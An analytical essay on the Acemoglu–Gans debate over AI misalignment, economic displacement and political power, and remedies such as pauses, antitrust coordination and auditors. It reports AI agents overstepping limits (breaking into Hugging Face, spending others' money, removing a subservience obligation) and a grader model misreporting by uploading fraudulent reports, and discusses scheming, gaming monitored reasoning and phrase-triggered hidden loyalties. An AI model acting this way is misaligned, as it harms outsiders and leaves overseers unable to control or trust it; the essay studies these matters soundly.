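Brittleness is a worse fit, because a brittle system should fail erratically, and these agents kept working around obstacles until they had what they needed. Their written reasoning also shows that they had considered whether they had permission, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much. Acemoglu makes a better comparison in the Norwegian version of the essay, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026). He writes that most people see the Hugging Face agents as a supercar with a will of its own that wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver, whereas he sees a car with an impressive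 engine whose steering and brakes don't work.

Even if AI systems might not do what their controllers want, it still matters what those controllers want. Acemoglu asks, "*Which* humans? *Whose* objectives?", since the leaders of AI companies don't want the same things as American workers or people in poor countries. Better alignment would make AI systems do what their controllers want, but other people might still have reason to worry.

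### Gans's reply

Acemoglu followed the essay with a series of questions on Twitter, and Gans, who had modeled a paperclip maker in 2017, answered them. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, likes the question of whose objectives AI serves and thinks science fiction missed it. Films such as *2001* assume that an intelligent machine will have a mind of its own, but in machine learning, Gans writes, "there is always a human choosing the objective function". The people who rate a model's answers or write its guardrails impose their judgment on it, and through it on everyone else, who may not notice. Gans mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without a public convention.

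But Gans points out that, in Acemoglu's explanation of the break-ins, the agents did what training had rewarded, and the measure used to reward them could not specify everything people cared about. The same problem underlies Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips because somebody told it to make them. Gans concludes that this is "the traditional concern of the AI Safety literature", and that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted.

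Gans is right about that. Acemoglu presents distortion as an alternative to superintelligence, but a system can have both, because distortion concerns what it aims at and superintelligence concerns how well it can achieve its aims. Greater capability doesn't correct a distorted aim. If anything, it makes the distortion matter more, because a more capable system can find more ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

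Gans's point about human objectives proves less than it seems to, because people choose what training rewards but not everything a model learns from it. OpenAI chose to reward completed tasks, but nobody there chose to teach the model to spend other people's money when a wallet looked abandoned. The human choice explains where the problem started, but the model may still have aims that nobody selected. HAL, the computer in *2001*, is also a poor example of a machine free of human instructions. In Arthur C. Clarke's novels, it breaks down because people gave it conflicting orders.

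They also disagree about what to do. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to narrow, well-defined jobs. Gans would rather let people experiment and deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with human employees, who have distortions of their own. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans's earlier paper in Economic Policy, explains that learning from real use works on the condition that people can reverse the rollout when it goes badly. They also have to find out that it has gone badly, and OpenAI took up to three months to notice some of what its agents had done.

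### How far Acemoglu has moved

In 2021 he told readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence, and in 2024 he still considered human misuse the most immediate danger. By September 2026 he considered it "obvious" that current models do things misaligned with human objectives. He called preventing rogue superintelligence "more urgent" than the broader problem of making AI serve society, but insisted that both matter and need different responses.

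He now accepts that misalignment exists and explains it as many safety researchers would. In his argument about Corporation X, people stay in control only until AI starts to act on its own, and the 2026 agents come uncomfortably close to doing that.

Acemoglu has changed his view of AI takeover much less. Nothing he has seen convinces him that people will lose control of AI systems "if they are better trained and monitored". Most safety researchers would accept that claim as he words it, but they worry that the condition won't be met, because nobody yet knows how to train and monitor a system more capable than its supervisors. Acemoglu treats better training as an ordinary engineering job that companies have neglected in their hurry. He may be right, but the essay's main support is a conjecture about overfitting that he admits nobody can check.

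His position is close to that of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) objects to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which also had large effects. The comparison helps in thinking about adoption but is less useful for the incidents, because electricity has no equivalent of an AI system looking for another way in after being refused access.

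Acemoglu's low estimate of productivity gains is consistent with his alarm about the break-ins, because unreliable agents would produce both small gains and frequent incidents. An agent that needs constant supervision saves an employer little money, and it can still do serious damage when nobody is watching.

### Distorted, or misaligned in the more dangerous sense?

A distorted system is already misaligned under the usual definition, so the disagreement between Acemoglu and many safety researchers is over whether such systems will develop aims that last across tasks and that they would hide or defend. Systems with such aims should look different from systems without them in at least some circumstances.

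| What to observe | If the system only chases a measure | If it has lasting aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that it can complete honestly | Little misconduct | Misconduct wherever it serves the aim |
| Access or money it obtains | It uses them for the task and then ignores them | It keeps them for later or passes them to other copies |
| Developers fix the scoring | Misconduct falls, including in new situations | Misconduct falls mainly where somebody is checking |
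| Instructions that threaten no task, such as a planned shutdown | It complies | It resists or conceals something |

Most of what OpenAI has disclosed fits the middle column. The agents sought data or money because their assignment required it, and nothing in Forlini's account suggests they had any further use for either. That favors Acemoglu's explanation over the idea that the agents had a secret plan.

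Some cases are harder to classify. Agents on the German wiki ran their own message board, which could have been a way to finish their tasks or the beginning of more independent behavior. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". An agent might do that because it prefers not to be subservient or because the obligation got in the way of a task, and the phrase alone doesn't show which. On October 6, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. It may have done so to get a better score or to cover for other systems.

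A model that behaves better when people are watching may still be pursuing only a high score. Such a model learns to avoid whatever the grader catches, so it will behave worse where nobody checks. To show that a model has some other goal, researchers would have to find deception that lowers its score, since a model pursuing only a high score would have no reason to deceive in that way.

Reading a model's reasoning helps for now. The agents in 2026 wrote down their doubts and excuses, which a model that was scheming carefully would not do. But if developers penalize models for what they write in their reasoning, the models may learn to stop writing such things without changing what they do.

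OpenAI's response will make some of this evidence harder to collect. The company says it has improved its grading, extended its monitoring and stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation. Cutting off the internet was sensible, but it removes the opportunity for this kind of misconduct regardless of the models' aims, so a fall in break-ins next year would reveal little about those aims. We would learn more if misconduct also fell in tasks where the opportunity remained.

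Either explanation is a problem for economists who assume that AI systems obey their owners, but a smaller one for those who worry mainly about who the owners are. An owner whose agents break other people's rules still usually gets the work done, and outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Australian government bear much of the harm. A company or ruler who didn't care about outsiders might even prefer such agents to scrupulous ones, at least until a grader started falsifying the reports they relied on.

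## Whether people who lose their economic value lose political power

The fear of labor displacement and the gradual-disempowerment argument both depend on the assumption that a ruler who acquires machines that work, fight and keep accounts as ordered will stop sharing power with people who have nothing left to offer.

Rulers have shared power because they needed people's work, taxes and military service, and because they feared revolts. AI might remove these reasons at different times. An economy could run without human workers years before an army could fight without soldiers, and unemployed people can still revolt.

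Economic value has never been enough on its own to give people political power. To have a say, they need to be hard to replace or dangerous to ignore. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and Kuwait but can't vote there, and an employer can usually replace one who complains. Slaves were worth a great deal to their owners but had no political power.

### Why elites gave away the vote

Acemoglu studied this problem long before he wrote about AI. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), he and Robinson ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would predictably tax them. In Britain, taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867, when Parliament passed the second of three major voting reforms, to 19% in 1927. An elite that feared revolution could have handed out money instead and kept its power.

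The elite can promise people money and later stop paying it. People can usually revolt only at certain moments, such as after a lost war or during a slump. Once the threat of revolt has passed, the elite has no reason to keep its promises, and people know this. Extending the vote changes who sets taxes from then on, which gives people a reason to believe that the payments will continue.

In an invented example of the model, a country has 100 people and a total income of 10,000. Twenty rich people earn 400 each and eighty poor people earn 25 each. The government can't tax more than 40% of income, because at higher rates people would switch to work it can't tax, and it has to share the revenue equally among everyone. If the poor get the vote, they choose the 40% rate and end up with 55 each, 15 from their own earnings and 40 from the state. If they revolt, they take over everything but destroy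 60% of it, which leaves them with 50 each. So they prefer the vote to a revolution, but would revolt rather than stay at 25 each.

The rich could also keep the vote to themselves and pay the poor only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is every second year, the poor average 40 a year. A revolution would bring them more, so the rich have to extend the vote. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the poor average 52, which is enough for them to accept the money without the vote. Oddly, a working class organized well enough to threaten revolt in most years is therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919.

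In this country, AI might first take over the work of the poor, shifting the income from that work to the rich while total income stays the same. Later, it might also guard property so well that a revolt would destroy 90% of the economy instead of 60%.

| What each poor person gets | Before AI | Machines do the work | Machines also guard property |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rich concede nothing | 25 | 0 | 0 |
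| If the poor get the vote | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| If the poor revolt | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |

The poor become harder to ignore when they lose their wages, because they then have nothing to lose by revolting. A revolution is worth more to them than the vote, so even democracy would not prevent one unless the government found a way to tax more than 40%. They lose their political power only when machines guard property. The rich can then satisfy them by paying 25 every second year, an average of 12.5 a year, without ever granting the vote. If revolt were completely hopeless, the rich would not need to pay anything.

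The model therefore supports the fear that people lose their political power once they can't threaten anyone, but gives little support to the idea that they lose it as soon as nobody needs their work. However, it leaves out strikes, because the rich in the model would earn just as much if the poor stayed at home. The poor can influence them only through fear. Before AI, real workers had more influence than the poor in the model, so they have more to lose.

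Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that an elite can't take the vote back. They concede that coups happen, but argue that people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. In their own account of France, the revolution of 1848 brought universal male suffrage, but a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. The assumption therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to exclude people, and replacing soldiers and officials with machines would make it easier.

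The vote can also be worth less than the model implies. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality.

### What frightened voters did in 1831

The British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Speeches like this are weak evidence that fear of revolution drove reform, because a politician who wants reform has reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it. Reform might also have happened because the elite's values changed, one party wanted new voters, or the middle class wanted allies against the rich.

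Acemoglu and Robinson give reasons to doubt each of these explanations. The ideas of Rousseau and Paine were familiar across Europe long before most countries acted on them. The Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform lost the next election, and their bill had added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where they were strong. Most middle-class politicians did not want workers to vote. However, Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably won British women the vote, because the suffragettes' campaign never seriously threatened a revolution.

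Women's suffrage suggests that people can gain power without being able to overthrow anyone. But Acemoglu and Robinson expect that votes for women had little effect on how much the rich paid, so the rich had little financial reason to resist. Supporting a whole population without jobs would cost the owners of AI more, though perhaps not a large share of their income if the economy had grown a hundredfold.

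Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolt changes how people vote. From August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm laborers in much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing" and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. These Swing riots fell between two general elections. The second, held that spring, was in effect a referendum on a bill to reform Parliament, which had passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301.

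Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many had occurred within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for earlier results, local occupations and the influence of wealthy patrons. Each additional riot raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would add about 4.5 points. The reformers' share actually rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots account for about a third of the increase. (Aidt and Franck say about half, which is more than their figures imply.)

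The riots did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, and riots more than 50 kilometers away had no detectable effect. Laborers might still have rioted most where voters already favored reform. Aidt and Franck therefore also estimated the effect using travel time from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the riots began, because rioting spread along the main roads. This and other methods gave estimates two to five times as large as the basic one.

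This is good evidence that people being replaced by machines could frighten others into political change. But the farm laborers still had no vote afterward. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding people with property. The riots also overwhelmed the local militias, and the government had to send troops. Voters would have much less reason to fear a riot if machines could put it down within an hour.

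Fear seems to have mattered less to the politicians. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied how members of Parliament had voted on the bill in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important, and some members expected their counties to gain seats. Violence had some influence, but only in towns. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats of revolution have also led to reform in other European countries and in Africa, so Britain is not the only case. Still, people without jobs could campaign peacefully as well as anyone, as long as politicians needed their support.

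### Governments that don't need taxpayers

A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, and so would a government funded by AI. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, gives three reasons why this might keep dictators in power. They can charge low taxes and hand out favors, so fewer people demand a say in government. They can afford more soldiers and police. And a country can get rich from oil without educating its people or creating the skilled jobs that let workers bargain with the elite. This last reason is close to what Myerson fears for the middle class.

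Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. Countries that exported more oil, gas and coal relative to the size of their economies scored lower five years later, after accounting for income, religion and their earlier level of democracy. Ross's estimate implies that a country with exports like Saudi Arabia's, where these fuels came to 34% of GDP, would score about 1.2 points lower than an otherwise similar country with no oil.

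Oil countries may also differ from others in ways that Ross did not measure. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past, and Ross mentions in a footnote that the effect of oil is then no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that kind of comparison in 2011, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil holds back democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and concluded that these resources might have harmed democracy in only eight.

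Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries provide almost no information about oil's effect on democracy. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at nearly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate if "oil producer" means at least $500 per person. They also point out that most of the 53 countries became more democratic over time, but much less so than countries without oil.

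Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments across the developing world nationalizing their oil in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits. The later effect of oil persists when Andersen and Ross compare countries with their own past, which answers the main objection to Ross's original study. But it may partly reflect the wave of democratization after 1980, which spread through Latin America and eastern Europe but largely missed the Middle East, where many of the biggest producers are. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, calls the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer "robust", and on the whole that seems fair.

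If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI on politics will depend on who collects the profits. A government that owned the data centers, or lived on taxes from a handful of them, would be in much the same position as Saudi Arabia's. If foreign companies took the profits, the government would still depend on its citizens, but those citizens would have less to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

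maximum revenue ÷ GDP = s ÷ (1 + ε · s)

Here s is the labor share and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If ε is 1, a labor share of 60% can yield tax revenue of up to 37.5% of GDP. That maximum falls to 9% at a labor share of 10%, and to about 1% at a share of 1%.

Irwin and colleagues also say that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is far from true of the two Gulf states, which have given their citizens free health care and many government jobs. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced benefits worth about $130 billion, but not an elected national legislature, which Saudi Arabia still lacks. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this response from an elite that can afford to buy off a threat. The Saudi case also suggests that people who lose their economic value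 might live comfortably for a long time without having any say.

No oil state has been able to do without people altogether. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil money on the military. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, which brought down his government. In Venezuela, oil workers went on strike in December 2002 to force out President Hugo Chávez, who still had the army. He dismissed about 18,000 of the workers, found enough others to keep some of the oil flowing, and stayed in power.

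A ruler with machines to work the oil fields and fight in the army would have been safe from both kinds of refusal. Judging from oil states, we would therefore probably underestimate how secure an automated dictatorship would be. But we may overestimate how quickly AI will have such effects, because a government can live on oil as soon as it has a well and a buyer, while replacing an army and a civil service with machines could take decades.

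### Democracies that came before the money

Norway ranks sixteenth on Ross's list of the states that rely most on oil, with fuel exports of 13% of GDP in 1995, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for women as well as men from 1913, and it found its first large oil field in 1969. By then it had parties, unions and courts that could argue about the money. Norway has saved much of the oil money in a public fund.

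Smith and Waldner describe other such cases in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource wealth helped make them major economic powers, and that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. The studies by Ross and by Andersen and Ross fit this pattern, since they mostly show that oil helps dictatorships survive and provide much less evidence that it destroys democracies. That is encouraging for people who already live in a democracy when AI takes over most work, though only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy.

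Norway still depends on its people's work, however. Most adults there have jobs and pay high taxes, and they staff the ministries, the army and the oil platforms. Its oil income is also only 13% of GDP, which is very different from machines earning 99% of all income. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a windfall, but not whether they would survive if the people who run them were no longer needed. Venezuela is a warning that they might not. It had held competitive elections for four decades when Chávez took office, yet within a few years of the strike he controlled the courts and most other checks on his power.

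Retired people are in some ways a better test than Norwegians. They do little paid work and could hardly win a violent conflict, yet governments in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions, because they vote in large numbers. This is a counterexample to the claim that political power always follows economic value. But retired people live among workers, who have parents and expect to retire themselves. A politician who abolished pensions would face opposition from those workers too. If nobody worked, the whole population would be in the position of pensioners, with no workers to support them.

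### Property in place of work

People who can't earn wages could still live on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can replace workers, wealth will concentrate among those who own and save the most. They favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because owners can move their money. With such a tax, people could share in the income from AI even if their work was worth nothing.

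Keeping people comfortable might take only a small share of a much larger economy. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of the country's wealth. If the economy grew a hundredfold and all income went to capital, a 2.5% share would be two and a half times today's entire national income. Many households own nothing and would depend on the tax, but paying for them would not be a great burden.

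Property is a much weaker bargaining tool than work. A hospital loses a nurse's skill when she goes on strike, but when an angry shareholder sells, the company carries on and the buyer collects the dividends. Shareholders can vote at company meetings, but their votes are proportional to their holdings, so the poorer half of the country would have about 2.5% of the votes. A government can also confiscate shares without their owners' help.

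South Korea and Taiwan provide some evidence of what happens when a government spreads property without spreading power. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how both governments, afraid of communist revolution, gave land to farmers around 1950. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both countries became fairly equal, but neither became a democracy for decades. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which people who own something have less reason to revolt, so the elite has less reason to share power. Spreading ownership of AI could therefore make people better off but easier to ignore politically. When South Korea did become a democracy, its government was facing mass protests, and its industries had come to need millions of educated workers.

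A second objection is that the owners might become impossible to dislodge. Rich companies often lose to poorer ones today because talent is hard to buy. The best engineers may prefer a small firm whose mission they believe in, and investors can't always tell who the best engineers are. But anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of an excellent AI engineer, so the richer company would usually win. People who owned a lot when AI replaced workers could then keep their lead, and nobody could catch up through ability or effort. The owners' ranking might still change slowly, because some save more than others, but that wouldn't help someone who started with nothing.

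Governments would also have less reason to tax those owners for the public's benefit, because a new data center might benefit the government more than a new school. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that inequality has fallen sharply only after mass-mobilization wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states. Large wars made governments need soldiers and the Black Death made workers scarce, which gave ordinary people more leverage. AI would reduce their leverage by making them less needed. Scheidel's history suggests that voters have seldom managed to tax capital in peacetime on the scale that Trammell and Patel have in mind, though it does not prove that they can't.

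### Owners who cannot check the accounts

Even rich and well-protected owners have to know what is being done with their property, which is hard if AI systems run companies faster than people can follow.

Random sampling makes the number of decisions less of a problem. An owner can't read a million decisions a day but could check 300 of them at random. If 1% of all decisions are dishonest, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the owner also has to recognize it. If people notice only one in fifty dishonest decisions, because the others look like sound business that is hard to follow, the owner's chance of catching any falls to about 6%.

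Shareholders already face a mild form of this problem, and they rely on auditors, courts and rival managers who understand the business. After AGI, owners could rely on other AI systems in the same way. So could tax collectors, who would otherwise have to believe whatever profits the companies reported. This would work only if the AI auditors were honest with their users and didn't share the aims of the systems they audited.

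## Whether the remedies help or hinder each other

An honest AI auditor would protect shareholders from a dishonest manager and everyone else from a misaligned system, but few remedies work against both dangers. People who fear misalignment mostly ask for alignment research, testing and slower development. People who fear concentrated power ask for competition, redistribution, democratic control and AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Several of these remedies help with one danger but do nothing about the other, or make it worse, which suggests that the two groups are describing different dangers.

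| Remedy | Risk from misaligned AI | Risk from concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Better alignment methods | Lower | Uncertain, since obedient AI also obeys a would-be dictator |
| A few closely guarded developers | Lower, with fewer places for something to go wrong | Higher |
| Wide release of powerful models | Higher, and nobody can recall published copies | Lower, if people can afford the computers to run them |
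| Slower development | Lower, if researchers use the time well | Depends on who slows down and who decides |
| Redistribution | About the same | Less poverty, but little extra leverage |
| AI that assists workers | Probably lower, because people stay involved | Lower, while employers need those people |

### How many developers

The remedies conflict most over how many companies should build the most capable systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 5% chance of catastrophically losing control of its AI. Suppose also that the chance of one group using AI to seize lasting power is 40% divided by the number of developers. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 57% with one developer, 74% with three, and 57% again with ten.

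If better alignment methods cut each developer's risk to 1%, the best number of developers rises to six or seven, and the chance of avoiding both catastrophes rises to 88%. People who want more competition therefore have a strong reason to support alignment research, even if misalignment isn't their main worry. The real relationship is more complicated, because companies that train AI in the same way could fail in the same way, and rivalry could make each of them more careless.

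### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026), the aim was to stop criminals and other bad actors from easily misusing the models. But while the pause lasts, Anthropic's own staff may have much better AI than anyone outside the company.

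Other companies could end up in the same position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to close the gap between private and public models by law. No company could use a model to help build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Without such a law, he expects the gap to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on filters, interfaces and legal review, and a company that expects to reach superintelligence first would rather spend that effort on getting there. It may also fear that releasing a model able to replace many workers would provoke the government, which might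 not notice the same model being used only inside the company.

Patel thinks the rule would serve both aims because outsiders would find faults the developer had missed, governments would see what was coming, and the leading company couldn't keep its advantage to itself. He answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to publish by arguing that using such models to build the next generation is even more dangerous.

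That reply is convincing if the danger is that the company can't tell what its model is doing, but weaker if the danger comes from users. A model might work honestly for a few hundred vetted engineers and still give a determined stranger instructions for a biological weapon. Patel treats the problems of safe public release as a subset of those a company must solve before letting a model build its successor, but resisting misuse by millions of strangers is an additional problem. He does allow companies time to build safeguards, and suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research.

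Public access also has limits as a way to spread power, because a company that rents out its model can raise the price or cut customers off. Publishing the model itself would prevent that, but then nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that two apparently contradictory letters from the industry point toward the same future. The criticism is fair insofar as both openness and caution can leave the same few companies with most of the computers.

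### Slowing down alone

Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

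In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project finds much less benefit. He estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, postponing AI able to match the best human researchers by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland's estimate of the benefit to everyone else could be consistent with Amodei's account of the harm to Anthropic, since a careful company can lose half its lead while hardly changing when dangerous systems arrive.

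The more effective version is a rule that applies to every company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on AI's role in building its successors and on the general pace of progress. He suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

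Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. His fear of concentrated power is therefore an argument for speed. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei's reason will seem weaker to someone who trusts neither American companies nor the Chinese government with superintelligence than to someone who trusts the companies more.

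### Slowing down together

Two months before Anthropic's pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations between rivals. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day, September 12.

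Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead attorney said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies governed its safety, so he evidently thinks the danger is real.

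Regulators find it hard to judge such an agreement because companies could want one whether or not AI is dangerous. In a simple example, two companies each earn 10 a year if both develop AI at full speed. If both slow down, each saves on training, loses no customers to the other, and earns 12. If only one slows down, it earns 4 and its rival earns 15. Neither will slow down alone, but both would profit from an agreement. Amodei writes that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes the plan workable to a safety researcher but sounds like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer.

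Most officials who commented took the lawyer's side. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant one. The idea had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

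The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Sam Altman said OpenAI could start the work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such an agreement needs special protection, and offered as one possible answer that existing antitrust principles make an exemption unnecessary. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but propose another way to organize safety talks.

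There is more agreement here than the lawsuit implies. Sharing test results or reports of break-ins shouldn't trouble anyone much. Agreeing on how fast to improve a product is harder to defend, because AI companies compete in large part on the pace of improvement. If a legislature set the pace, the companies would not be colluding, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for such a law. But the law would give the government a different kind of concentrated power. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that keeps officials from deciding arbitrarily or in secret. Without that process, a government could use the same power to punish a company that refused to help it spy on citizens.

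### Voters, experts and walls

In the Twitter exchange that Gans collected in October, Acemoglu argued that democratic institutions should decide AI's direction if the technology is even half as important as AI companies say. The companies say it will transform jobs, science, politics and daily life, but they also say that experts should guide it. Acemoglu finds these claims hard to reconcile in a democracy.

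He sets out the opposing argument, which is that voters are polarized, most people don't understand AI well enough, competition between companies and with China imposes enough discipline, and the industry's leaders are ethical enough to trust within those limits. He is unconvinced, and replies to the first point that big decisions sometimes bring a divided society together. The point about understanding seems the strongest of the four. Although voters can't judge whether a training method is safe, they can decide how much risk to accept for faster growth, and Jones's model suggests that the answer depends heavily on what people want.

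Slower development would give both voters and safety researchers more time, and Amodei cites time for public deliberation as a reason to slow down. The two groups may still want to use that time differently. For example, a legislature could spend a year debating jobs without considering whether anyone can detect a deceptive model.

Acemoglu proposes confining AI to safe domains. Gans describes this as restricting its use instead of building guardrails into its training, and as treating AI more like an engineered pathogen than an everyday tool. He objects that it would slow discovery and put experimentation "in the hands of the few". He argues that under such a policy most people would never have tried AI and startups would have had no chance. He admits to a bias, because cautious regulators would probably have forbidden his own startup. He also points out that Acemoglu, in his latest book,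 complains about this kind of top-down engineering when governments apply it to people.

Gans is right about confinement that restricts who may experiment. If a regulator licenses only a handful of companies to work on powerful AI, those companies will learn faster and become harder to challenge. A rule that restricts what AI may do, such as one barring any AI agent from moving money without a person's approval, would apply to OpenAI and to a startup alike. But it would still cost small firms more if they had to prove that they comply, so Gans's objection partly applies to it too.

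Confinement also fits the kind of AI Acemoglu wants for economic reasons. In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (Me, Myself, and AI, 2026), he argues for AI that creates new tasks and complements people's skills, and warns that current incentives favor automation and centralization. If a system helps a nurse read test results but can't run the ward, the nurse keeps a job and can notice the system's mistakes. Building AI this way is one of the few remedies on the economists' list that should also reduce the risk from misalignment. But a hospital that can buy a system to run the whole ward may prefer it.

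### Measures that serve both aims

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could look for both dangers. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place alongside a bank's employees. He wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

Access to the training process is especially important for finding out whom an AI system secretly serves. Suppose a company executive has trained a model to obey him whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase, and one test in a million would include it. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of finding the hidden loyalty. Someone who can read the training data and see who changed it has a much better chance. The auditor could also give the model pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits. The auditor would then need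 to confirm that the army or ministry using the model had received the version that passed.

The two dangers call for different auditors, though. A government agency could test well for misalignment in private. But if the worry is that the government itself wants AI systems loyal to it, the auditors need to be independent of the executive and able to report to a court, the legislature or the public. AI companies also shouldn't be able to choose a more lenient auditor.

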